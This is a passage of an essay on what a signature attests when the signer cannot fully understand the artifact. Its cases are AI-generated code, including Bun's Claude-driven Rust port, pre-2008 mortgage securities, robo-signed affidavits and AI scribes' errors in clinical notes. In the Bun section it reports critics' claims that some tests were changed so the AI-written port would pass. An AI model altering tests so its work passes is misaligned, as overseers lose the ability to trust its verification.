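| 21 CFR 11.50 | Yes | State what the signature means | No |
| Rule 11 | Yes | Make a reasonable inquiry and read the authorities cited | In part: whether the law supports the claims |
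| Kernel sign-off | Yes | Certify the right to submit, and review any AI-generated code | No explicit requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification | Oversee the system | No, only the system's capacities, limits and output |
| GDPR Article 22 | No | Play a real part in the decision, if it is not to count as solely automated | No explicit requirement |

Rule 11 comes closest to requiring that signers understand what they sign. A lawyer who can't follow the argument in a brief has little basis for certifying that existing law supports it, so the duty to inquire requires some understanding. Judges can enforce that duty partly because a brief lists its authorities, and an opponent can look them up one at a time, even if there are 60.

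The retry code has no equivalent list. Under the kernel's rule, the engineer would have had to review all 4,000 lines. She might have reviewed them carefully and still found nothing wrong, because two parts of the code can each look correct but together charge a customer twice.

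## When does an artifact become too large or opaque for its signer?

The engineer could have read all 4,000 lines before she merged them, but at 400 lines an hour that would have taken ten hours. The rate comes from a study of 2,500 code reviews at the technology company Cisco, which ended in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives 400 to 500 lines an hour as about the fastest anyone should go, and concludes that above 1,000 lines an hour the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, so the engineer would have needed at least seven sittings. Smart Bear, which made the reviewing software, analysed the data. It counted the defects reviewers found rather than testing what they understood, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long careful reading takes.

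Ten hours is inconvenient but possible. With other artifacts, a signer who wanted to understand everything would fail, for one of three reasons.

- **Size.** The signer could read any page of the artifact, but not all of it in the time available. An example is a 900-page contract that arrives on Thursday for signature on Friday.
- **Missing expertise.** The signer couldn't follow the artifact even with unlimited time, but somebody else could. A hospital manager who approves the purchase of a scanner may need a physicist to explain the specification.
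- **Epistemic opacity.** No reader could follow the relevant steps. A council may approve a flood plan based on a computer simulation, and nobody could work through the billions of calculations behind the predicted water level.

The difference matters to an outsider who reviews the work later. The engineer's colleague may have weeks to study code that she had to release in an afternoon, and he can ask a specialist for help if he doesn't know the programming language. But he couldn't retrace the flood simulation even with extra time and a specialist's help.

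### Humphreys's two definitions

Philosophers took up the term "epistemic opacity" largely because of Paul Humphreys, who studied how computers change science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished a weaker and a stronger form:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements.
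- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to a person if and only if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

The relevant elements depend on the process and the person. One mathematician may treat a proof step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

The weaker definition covers all three obstacles. The retry code was epistemically opaque to the engineer when she merged it because she hadn't studied how it worked. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that such opacity can shrink as a person learns more, and that a process can be more opaque to one person than to another. Essential opacity is limited to cases where no reader could understand the process. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque, because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group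 could in practice reproduce or understand them.

Both definitions apply to processes. As San Pedro notes, an algorithm or an equation is not opaque in itself. With AI-written code, it is easy to confuse the running of the code with the computation inside the model that produced it. The colleague can learn how the retry code runs by studying it. The model's computation is much more likely to be essentially opaque, since it consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic on numbers that mean little to a reader. The colleague doesn't need to follow that arithmetic to find out what the code does, but he might need to if he wants to know why the model chose a queue over a timer. So people may be able to read an entire artifact and still have no way to trace why it was designed that way.

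A more detailed record isn't necessarily easier to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water and produced "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Training signers may not help either. Accounts of opacity usually attribute it to people's limits, such as a lack of technical skill, poor practice or human nature, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes.

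### A million lines in 11 days

The clearest recent example of sheer size is Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the Zig code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. In the main account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he was describing his employer's product.

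| Text | Lines | Hours to read once, at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's retry code | 4,000 | 10 |
| Bun in Zig, without comments | 535,496 | about 1,340 |
| Bun's Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | about 1,950 |
| Lines the merge added | 1,009,272 | about 2,520 |

The two figures for the Rust version come from different dates and may not count the same files, but on either figure, one person reading 40 hours a week would need roughly a year to read the code. The port took 11 days. Someone reading around the clock for all 11 would have covered about a tenth of the lines that the merge added. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than three hours to read.

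Sumner therefore put most of his effort into the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two looked for faults, and another applied corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed lines but not the translating copy's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong.

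The main check on the result was Bun's test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system they make 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. However, *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, an article in the Dutch trade publication Techzine, reported critics' claims that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both accounts could be true, but a test changed to fit the new code is weaker evidence that the two versions behave alike.

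Sumner also compared "a lot" of the code side by side with the Zig and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He doesn't say how many lines he read or which ones, so an outsider can't tell whether a person looked at a given line before the merge.

By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. In one, the Rust code set a storage size to 64 where the Zig code had used a larger number, and the value was labelled a "stand-in" in a comment beside it. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Anybody who reached that line could have seen that it was unfinished, so the obstacle to catching the fault was the size of the port.

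To spot another fault by comparing the code, a reader had to know about a difference between Zig and Rust. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but Zig ran the function call inside it in every version of the program, while Rust left the call out of the version that users receive. Sumner says most of the faults came from code that looked the same but behaved differently.

### Why Bun is a favourable case

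Sumner says anyone who understood Bun's Zig code will understand the Rust port, because it keeps the same structure. If an outsider asks why part of Bun is designed a certain way, the answer will often be that the Zig version was designed that way, and the people who wrote that version may remember why. In the retry code, however, the model replaced a failing design with a new one, so reading the old code won't show why the new code has a queue.

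The tests also depended on years of human decisions about what Bun should do. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that a team attempting a similar rewrite would need an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite. Even a good suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a formal proof can cover every case for a property somebody has stated precisely. The engineer's tests passed too, and evidently none checked for the sequence of events that charged customers twice.

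Bun's advantage may not last, because knowledge of the Zig original will explain less of the Rust code as the two diverge. Bun (2026) announced the stable Rust release on 20 August, and Sumner had already said that the team would gradually rework the code into a style more natural to Rust. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a critical user, counted 15,800 commits in one month from an account called "robobun" and 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Commit counts don't measure how much each commit changed, however.

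### How well do people know code they generated?

Sumner knew Bun before the model worked on it. More often, a developer asks a model for something new and then has to explain it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well such developers understand the result.

The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each was given three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one unaided, solved another with help from a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition across participants. They didn't announce the comprehension test in advance, because participants might then have studied the code more closely than usual.

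The researchers then planted small errors in the code, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. Each participant had to find four errors in their own code, four in the code they had made with the chatbot, and five in a solution they had never seen. Participants could not use outside help.

| Code | Share of planted errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
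| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants knew the generated code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. They reported finding 59% of the errors in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. On this scale, the chatbot seems worthwhile, since it cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and participants spent only about 30 seconds longer searching for errors in the code they had made with it.

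In an analysis the researchers had not planned, participants who kept more of the chatbot's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find errors. Ten participants, including one who summed up his approach as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

The participants could partly judge how well they understood the code. Each extra point on a five-point scale of self-rated understanding was associated with about 20% less time per error. An outsider might therefore learn something from a sign-off that asked people to rate their understanding, although 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored both pieces of code the same. People might also rate themselves more generously if they knew an auditor would read the answer.

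The experiment is too small in scale to settle what the payment engineer would know. Each task involved a single method, a short named block of code, and the test came soon after the programming. The difference between self-written and generated code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Finding a planted error may also measure memory more than understanding, as Oertel and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody had to explain why the code was designed as it was. Several participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks, and over a whole codebase such gaps could add up to *comprehension debt*, where a team understands less of its system than it needs to maintain it.

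The chatbot was a fairly small model that participants had to prompt and copy from, which probably kept them more involved than a coding agent would. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with 54 students. Those who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse than chatbot users on questions about their own code, including what it was for. The coding agent users were closer to the engineer's position when her colleague asks about the queue.

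### Haven't people always signed things they didn't understand?

A minister signs regulations that officials drafted, and few home buyers could explain every clause of their mortgage. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that human minds are often opaque to each other, in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* connects Humphreys's idea with much older writing about the division of labor, including Adam Smith's. If a director can sign for the work of a hundred employees whose thoughts she can't inspect, it may seem arbitrary to worry when a model does the drafting.

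Humphreys acknowledged that scientists and mathematicians also divide their work so that no one person understands all of it, but he held that the sources of opacity in computing are "very different". One difference is that when people divide up a proof, somebody usually understands each part, while a simulation can be run without anyone ever following its individual steps.

Signing without full understanding was often tolerable, partly because other people could explain what the document meant. If a judge asks what clause 14 of a regulation means, the minister may not know, but she can send the question to the official who drafted it. The official can also say which alternatives the department rejected. A home buyer may never meet the author of her mortgage, but the same clauses appear in thousands of others, and lawyers and courts have already worked out what they mean. People also wrote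 slowly enough that they rarely produced much more than their colleagues could read.

Model-written work can lack all of these supports. Only the engineer's company uses her retry code, so no outside community has examined it, and the model can write faster than any team can read. A model can partly stand in for the absent author. The colleague could ask one to explain what the code does, then check the explanation against the code. An explanation of why the original model chose the queue is harder to check, and Mitchell and colleagues' warning about misleading reasons applies to it. The engineer is the closest to a human author, and the experiment suggests that she would know more about the code than a stranger but less than if she had written it.

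The old arrangement was less reliable than this comparison implies, since companies still run old programs whose authors have all left. Their successors manage by testing the software and studying it piece by piece, as the colleague will have to do. But those authors left gradually, over years, and the company had a chance to question them first. With the retry code, there was nobody to ask about the design even on the day it was merged.

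The signer has some control over an artifact's size. Seven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they now ask a model for less code at a time. If the engineer had requested the retry code in 200-line pieces, she could have read each in half an hour. Reading it all would still have taken ten hours, but she would probably have found the queue while it was still easy to ask for a timer instead.

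## What did signatures on complex securities record before 2008?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought securities whose full documentation ran to millions of pages, and lenders, lawyers, loan reviewers and executives each signed for some part of the process. People produced all of it without AI, so the episode shows what signatures can record about documentation too long to read when no AI is involved. Much of the evidence comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), a ten-member body that the US Congress set up to examine the causes of the crisis.

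### From one mortgage to a CDO-squared

A mortgage entitles the lender to monthly payments for up to 30 years. Many lenders sold their mortgages soon after making them, and banks combined thousands at a time into pools. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) describes what happened to these pools next, drawing on interviews with 90 traders, modellers, rating agency staff and others.

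1. A company that exists only to own the pool sells *mortgage-backed securities* (MBSs), which entitle investors to the borrowers' payments. It divides them into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the others only when the ones below are worthless.
2. A second company buys low-rated tranches of many MBSs and sells tranches of its own. These are *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs).
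3. A third company buys low-rated tranches of many CDOs and divides them up again, which produces a "CDO-squared".

In a typical pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, 81% of the value was rated AAA, the top rating, and only 3% was rated BBB, a much lower one. Yet a CDO made of those BBB tranches could have AAA ratings on 76% of its value, because losses in one pool need not coincide with losses in another. The BBB tranche of such a pool began to lose money when the pool had lost 1%, and had nothing left at 4%. If all the pools lost 4% at the same time, the CDO would have no money to pay even its AAA investors.

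Different people signed at each step.

| Step | Who typically signed | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | The borrower and the lender's staff | The application, the promise to repay and the approval |
| Sale of the mortgage | The lender and the buyer | A contract with promises about the loans, such as that they met the lender's guidelines |
| MBS | The issuing company, the firm collecting payments and a trustee | The contract governing the pool |
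| CDO or CDO-squared | The issuing company, a trustee and often a manager | The contract governing the securities, and an agreement to choose the assets |

A CDO's manager agreed to choose tranches, which did not normally include checking the loans inside them. To find out whether a borrower behind a CDO-squared really had a job, an outsider would have had to work down through several layers of documents. The people who signed the top layer had usually not done that.

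### Haldane's billion pages

Haldane (2013), in *Rethinking the financial network*, estimated that a diligent investor would have to read about 200 pages to understand an MBS and more than a billion to understand a CDO-squared. Andrew Haldane gave the paper as a speech in 2009, when he was responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England. *BoE stability chief*, a Risk.net report, and Chittum at the Columbia Journalism Review soon repeated the billion-page figure.

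The billion is a mistake, and anyone can check it against Haldane's own table. In his typical case, a CDO-squared has a 300-page prospectus and contains tranches of 125 CDOs. Each CDO also has a 300-page prospectus and contains tranches of 150 MBSs, at 200 pages each. For one CDO, Haldane correctly adds the CDO's prospectus to those of its MBSs:

300 + (150 × 200) = 30,300 pages

A CDO-squared contains 125 of these, plus its own prospectus:

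300 + (125 × 30,300) = 3,787,800 pages

Haldane's formula instead multiplies the pages of the MBS prospectuses by the pages of the CDO prospectus:

300 + (200 × 150 × 300 × 125) = 1,125,000,300

| Product | Pages | Time to read at a page a minute, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| MBS | 200 | Just over 3 hours |
| CDO | 30,300 | About 13 weeks |
| CDO-squared, corrected | 3,787,800 | About 30 years |
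| CDO-squared, as published | 1,125,000,300 | About 9,000 years |

Even the corrected figure is probably too high, because it assumes that no MBS appears twice. If none did, Haldane's CDO-squared could contain 93.75 million mortgages. Hardie and MacKenzie describe 19.6 million as approaching half of all US mortgages, so an American CDO-squared the size of Haldane's must have included many pools more than once. There were probably no more than about two million different pages.

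Haldane's main point still holds, because no investor was going to spend 30 years reading before a purchase. But the correction changes the kind of obstacle investors faced. About 400 people could read 3.8 million pages in a month if somebody paid them. Each would then know only a four-hundredth of the product, and they would still have to combine what they had learned. Brunnermeier and Oehmke (2009) warn in *Complexity in Financial Markets* that disclosing more can make this worse, because it gives an investor with limited time more documents to sort through.

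### Bad loans in plain sight

Even a buyer with time to read everything could have missed bad assets. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) proved in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that, in a simplified market, a seller can hide bad assets among CDOs in a way that buyers probably cannot detect with any feasible amount of computing. A shorter version with the same title explains the idea for non-specialists.

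Suppose a bank has loans in 100 classes, grouped by region and credit score, and knows that 20 of the classes are bad. Buyers know roughly how many bad classes to expect, but not which ones. The bank divides the loans among many CDOs, each of which pays in full unless too many of its loans default. If the bank did this at random, the bad loans would be spread fairly evenly and nearly every CDO would pay in full. But the bank can put just enough extra bad loans into some of the CDOs to make them likely to fail.

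The buyers can see every loan in every CDO, but they don't know which classes are bad, so they have to look for any set of classes that turns up suspiciously often in the same CDOs. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 classes out of 100, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 17,000 years to try them all. A buyer with unlimited computing power would find the trap. For buyers with limited computing power, the result depends on a conjecture that no method of finding it is fast enough when the numbers are large. Cryptographers have proposed basing encryption on the same problem, which is some evidence that it is hard.

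This is a theorem about a model, and it does not show that any bank did this. Hardie and MacKenzie point out that banks lost heavily on AAA tranches of CDOs they had put together themselves, so whatever private information they had did not protect them. The model matters for legibility because a buyer can read a complete and accurate record of what is in a CDO before signing and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. An investigator should have an easier job after the defaults, because by then the bad classes are known and the investigator can count them.

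### Seven cents a mortgage

Analysts had software that could model these products. The most widely used program, Intex, stored each deal's structure in a file, usually prepared by the bank selling the deal. A buyer entered assumptions, such as how many borrowers would default, and Intex calculated what each tranche would pay. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees demonstrated this on a mortgage-backed security. He entered simplified assumptions in about 20 seconds, and Intex took about 30 more to run the calculation.

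Estimating a rough price required running a model about 100,000 times with different assumptions. This was possible for an MBS, but a single run for a CDO took hours if it started from the individual loans. At three hours each, 100,000 runs would take one computer 34 years, so analysts did a handful, with one likely scenario and perhaps three bad ones. Some CDOs also bought tranches of each other, which made even one run practically impossible.

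Investors also had little money to spend on analysis. Hardie and MacKenzie calculated how much $100 million in the highest-yielding AAA tranche of three actual deals would earn per underlying mortgage, above the cost of borrowing the money.

| | MBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Mortgages underneath | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
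| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

The return rose with each layer, but the number of mortgages rose much faster, so the return per mortgage fell to seven cents, too little to pay for examining one. One bank's annual subscription to Intex cost $1.5 million, more than the whole return on the CDO-squared. Banks also often sold every tranche of a new MBS within four hours, which left little time to examine the mortgages.

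Most buyers therefore relied on ratings. But the agencies didn't base their CDO ratings on the underlying loans either. They treated each MBS tranche much like a corporate bond and assumed that tranches had only a modest tendency to fail together, with a correlation of about 0.3. Staff at one agency tried a method that relied more directly on the loans and got a correlation of about 0.8, but this remained a small experiment, and the agency kept rating CDOs as before.

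Funding and incentives also contributed to the crisis, so it would be a mistake to blame it mainly on documents nobody understood. Banks funded many of these securities with overnight loans, and capital rules encouraged them to hold large amounts with little of their own money at risk. CDO managers earned a percentage of the volume they handled, so they did best by analysing little and buying a lot. Brunnermeier and Oehmke add that shares in Goldman Sachs were arguably harder to value from the underlying assets than a single CDO tranche, because Goldman owned CDOs as well as many other assets. Few investors worried about this, since active trading gave them a price to start from. Traders in mortgage securities had a similar starting point in an index called the ABX. When trading in the index dried up, they had to value the securities by analysing the underlying loans.

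### Clayton's grades

Some people did look at individual loans. Banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the pools they were thinking of buying, and Clayton had 50% to 70% of this market, its former president told the FCIC, according to HuffPost. Beal (2010), in *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, explained the system to the commission as one of Clayton's senior vice presidents. Reviewers compared each file with the lender's guidelines and gave the loan a grade:

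- Grade 1 meant that the loan met the guidelines.
- Grade 2 meant that it did not, but had enough compensating factors, such as large savings.
- Grade 3 meant that it did not and lacked them.

In late 2005 Clayton began introducing more detailed codes. One of them, 2W, marked a loan that Clayton had graded 3 but the client had accepted anyway.

The FCIC obtained the totals for Clayton's reviews. Clayton failed 28% of the 911,039 loans it reviewed, and its clients waived the objection for 39% of those failures, according to HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks former Clayton exec says*. That is about 255,000 failures and 99,000 waivers, or roughly one waiver for every nine loans reviewed.

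This is an excellent record of what was done. An outsider with the file could see that a particular bank had accepted a particular loan after its own contractor had objected, but the bank's reasons are less clear. Clayton documented its basis for changing a grade, but Beal mentions no such requirement for waivers granted by clients.

Even a recorded reason could be doubtful. In a deposition reprinted in *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013), someone who had reviewed loans for Clayton and a competitor alleged that Bear Stearns representatives once told supervisors that reviewers should look for compensating factors, because the bank was willing to buy loans outside the guidelines. If that is true, the file would contain a reason that someone looked for after the bank had already decided.

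The totals are an imprecise measure of loan quality. Beal told the commission that a grade of 3 did not mean a loan was bad, and that some exceptions were trivial, such as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010), Clayton complained that analysts had misinterpreted its reports. Clients usually sent only 10% to 20% of a pool and generally didn't tell Clayton whether they had picked loans at random or because they looked risky, so the totals can't be used to estimate how many of the unreviewed loans would have failed. Clayton also assumed the documents in each file were genuine, so a careful reviewer could give grade 1 to a loan whose borrower had forged a payslip.

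Investors had no access to Clayton's reports, although these were the best record of the loans' quality and existed before the sale. The reports belonged to Clayton's clients, and to Beal's knowledge the prospectuses did not mention Clayton's work.

### What executives certified

Executives signed for their companies as a whole. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission and its accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses.

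The section 302 certificate goes further than most sign-offs, because executives have to examine the process that produces the numbers as well as the report. But they certify the report based only on their own knowledge, so an executive who doesn't know what is inside the company's CDOs can truthfully certify that they know of nothing wrong with the figures. The certificate also doesn't cover any particular security, and banks usually sold CDOs privately, outside the public reporting system to which section 302 applies.

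The law let Citigroup's executives certify its reports faster than the bank could analyse what it owned. Hardie and MacKenzie recount that in late 2007 Citigroup told regulators it had left AAA-rated CDOs out of its calculation of how much capital it needed for its trading positions. The regulators told it to include them as soon as possible. To do so, Citigroup had to go back to the individual mortgages, which took several months, while section 302 required its executives to certify a new report every quarter. This doesn't prove that they certified anything they knew to be false.

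### Robo-signing

The clearest cases of signing without knowledge came after the crash, when millions of borrowers had stopped paying. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. The lender often proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement that someone swears is true from personal knowledge of the lender's records. Companies that collected mortgage payments needed enormous numbers of affidavits, and some of their employees signed them all day without checking the contents. Journalists and lawyers called this "robo-signing".

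Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, became the best-known example. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, he testified that he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. In a Maine case, he said that he looked at the figures but did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. A notary was supposed to watch him sign, but did not.

Stephan's signature correctly recorded who had acted, so a homeowner's lawyer knew whom to question. The questioning exposed the practice because Stephan could not vouch for what he had signed. The affidavits could be traced to him, but he could explain almost nothing about them, since he had signed each one because it had reached his desk. The debts may often have been real and the figures right, but his signature was no evidence of that.

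At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, employees even signed other people's names. The signature of one colleague, Linda Green, appeared in many different handwritings. The company's founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a scheme that had produced more than a million fraudulently signed documents. That year, the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required affidavits to be based on the signer's own review of the records.

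### What investigators could reconstruct

Investigators learned a great deal despite these gaps. FCIC's *All In*, a chapter of the commission's final report, describes New Century, a large subprime lender whose internal auditors rated its loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews in one year. The head of its lending subsidiary then cut the auditors' budget, explaining in a memo that the group was "out of control" and was trying to dictate business practices instead of auditing them. An outsider can therefore tell who acted, what he did and, by his own account, why. He wrote the memo because he had to justify a budget to colleagues, which gives some support to the idea that people record their reasons when they expect questions.

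The investigators mainly struggled to find out whether buyers had examined what they bought. Meeting notes from the FCIC (2010) describe a discussion of cases to refer to the Justice Department. In one case, the purchase of some CDO tranches might have been improper if the buyer had not done proper due diligence. Staff knew which tranches had been sold and who had bought them, but not whether anybody had done the due diligence. The engineer's colleague had the same problem with her merge.

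HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded firms had traded mortgage securities they had never examined, and some they knew were defective. Six Democrats on the commission endorsed its report, but the Republicans dissented over the causes of the crisis. Both groups had the same records, so a good record of who did what was not enough for them to agree on why the system failed.

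### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The comparison with AI is strongest on economics. With each new layer of securities, the number of mortgages to check grew much faster than the money available for checking them. CDO buyers therefore had an incentive to rely on a rating instead of checking the mortgages. If a company adopts a language model to save ten hours of an engineer's time, and reading the result takes ten hours, it has the same incentive to rely on passing tests instead.

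The 2008 record also suggests that adding signatures would not help much. More professionals worked on each CDO than work on almost any piece of software, and many of them signed honestly for the part they had handled. Clayton's reviewers found problems in individual loans, but their findings went no further than the client. A software team could lose information the same way, for example if a reviewer's doubts stay in a chat window and only the approval goes into the project's history.

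The comparison is weaker here because a CDO and the retry code are hard to understand in different ways. Lawyers wrote the CDO contracts and could explain the clauses, whereas the retry code has no human author to ask. But an investor who understood a CDO's documents perfectly still would not have known whether house prices would fall. The engineer's colleague can run the retry code on a spare machine, feed it the same failed payment a thousand times and see when it charges twice. A CDO's buyers could simulate defaults, but they had to guess how often real borrowers would default together, and they could check that guess only once, against the actual defaults.

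The motives also differ. Lenders and arrangers could pass much of the risk to others, and some people lied on loan applications to get the money. The engineer has no buyer to deceive, and her own company bears the cost when customers pay twice. She is more like one of Clayton's clients than one of its reviewers, because she can approve a doubtful item and has to deal with the consequences. But Clayton's clients received a list of objections before they waived them, while the engineer approved 4,000 lines without such a list.

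## What does a clinician's signature on an AI-drafted note attest?

A clinical note is harder to check than the retry code that charged customers twice. The engineer's colleague could always find that exact code in the project's history. The note describes a conversation, and perhaps an examination, and a doctor who reads it a year later usually has no other record of the visit to compare it with.

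Many clinicians now produce these notes with an *ambient AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The health service in England uses 27 of these products, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The clinician can edit the draft before signing it. This is human execution, since a person puts the note into the patient's record. But the AI also drafts the account that an outsider would use to find out what the clinician did, so an error in the draft can corrupt the evidence needed to discover it.

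### From the consultation to the chart

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. In one of them, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, and dropped the idea in the next breath. One scribe's note read "Thumb spica applied". In a clinic, a mistake like that would pass through roughly these steps:

1. An app records the consultation, including the clinician's words "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm".
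2. Software turns the speech into a transcript. The change of mind should still be there, unless the software mishears it.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note. At this point the abandoned splint becomes one that the clinician fitted.
4. The clinician reads the draft, or doesn't, and can change it.
5. The clinician signs, and the note enters the patient's record under their name.
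6. The clinic or the scribe's vendor deletes the recording.

Until the last step, anyone with access to the recording could find the mistake quickly. Afterwards, the note, which misstates what the clinician did, may be the only written account of the visit.

However, a note typed from memory never had a recording behind it, so a scribe leaves better evidence than the older practice did while the audio lasts. The clinician can also check the draft more easily than the engineer could check the retry code, which took study. The clinician took part in the consultation and can compare the draft with what they remember, without knowing anything about the model. Their signature could therefore attest that a person who was in the room found the account accurate. That would be valuable to a later reader, but the reader also needs some way to tell whether the clinician made the comparison.

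### What does an unedited note show?

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot in the summer of 2024 at UC Davis Health, an academic medical centre in California. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, all from their own consultations and usually on the day of the consultation.

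Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 64 drafts (18%). Made-up information appeared in 41 drafts (11.5%), and another 33 included something from the conversation by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. One draft contained an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. The physicians considered most errors minor or moderate, but judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

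An omission is also the hardest error for an outsider to find, because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. Taylor and colleagues counted something as an omission if the physician would have included it when writing without the AI. Nobody but the physician could have applied that test, even with the recording.

The scribe's vendor measured how many words the physicians changed, although technical problems limited the note-level figures to 960 notes. The physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes, about 15%, exactly as the scribe had drafted them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

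A note can go unedited for at least three reasons. The physician may have read it closely and found nothing to fix, skimmed it, or signed it without looking. The signed note is the same in all three cases. The first is probably common, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed.

Edits are not much better as evidence of careful reading. Someone who rewrites the opening paragraph may not have read the treatment plan, and the percentage of the note that was edited doesn't show whether the edits mattered. The Next Web describes a patient in England who was wrongly told that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". Restoring that word would change only 0.2% of a 500-word note.

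Taylor and colleagues suggest that health systems monitor the share of unedited notes over time for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. This monitoring could reveal a change across a hospital, but not whether anybody had read a particular patient's note.

A reviewer can find the errors in a document and still leave a misleading record. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a newsletter article, describes a 2025 case in London involving an AI tool that summarises medical documents, not an ambient scribe. A healthy man in his twenties had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the tool invented a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road". As a result, he was invited to a diabetic eye screening. According to the NHS, the employee who checked the summary had spotted problems but got distracted and saved the original version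 instead of the corrected one. Anyone who knew only that a person had checked and saved the summary would conclude that the person had accepted it. However, the entry was clearly marked as AI-generated, so the nurse who later questioned it could see where it had come from.

### What three scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues tried to count the errors in scribe notes without relying on the clinicians who would sign them. They used 142 consultations, including British recordings with actors as patients, simulated American visits, and some they had written themselves. Three AI scribes produced 565 notes from these. A language model checked every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the remaining errors by comparing the note with the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements.

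The models failed to refute 618 findings, which came from 177 notes (31.3%). Several findings often concerned the same mistake, so there were probably closer to 265 distinct errors. Many of these errors would mislead a reader about who had done what, or why.

| What happened in the consultation | What the note contained | Question a later reader would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
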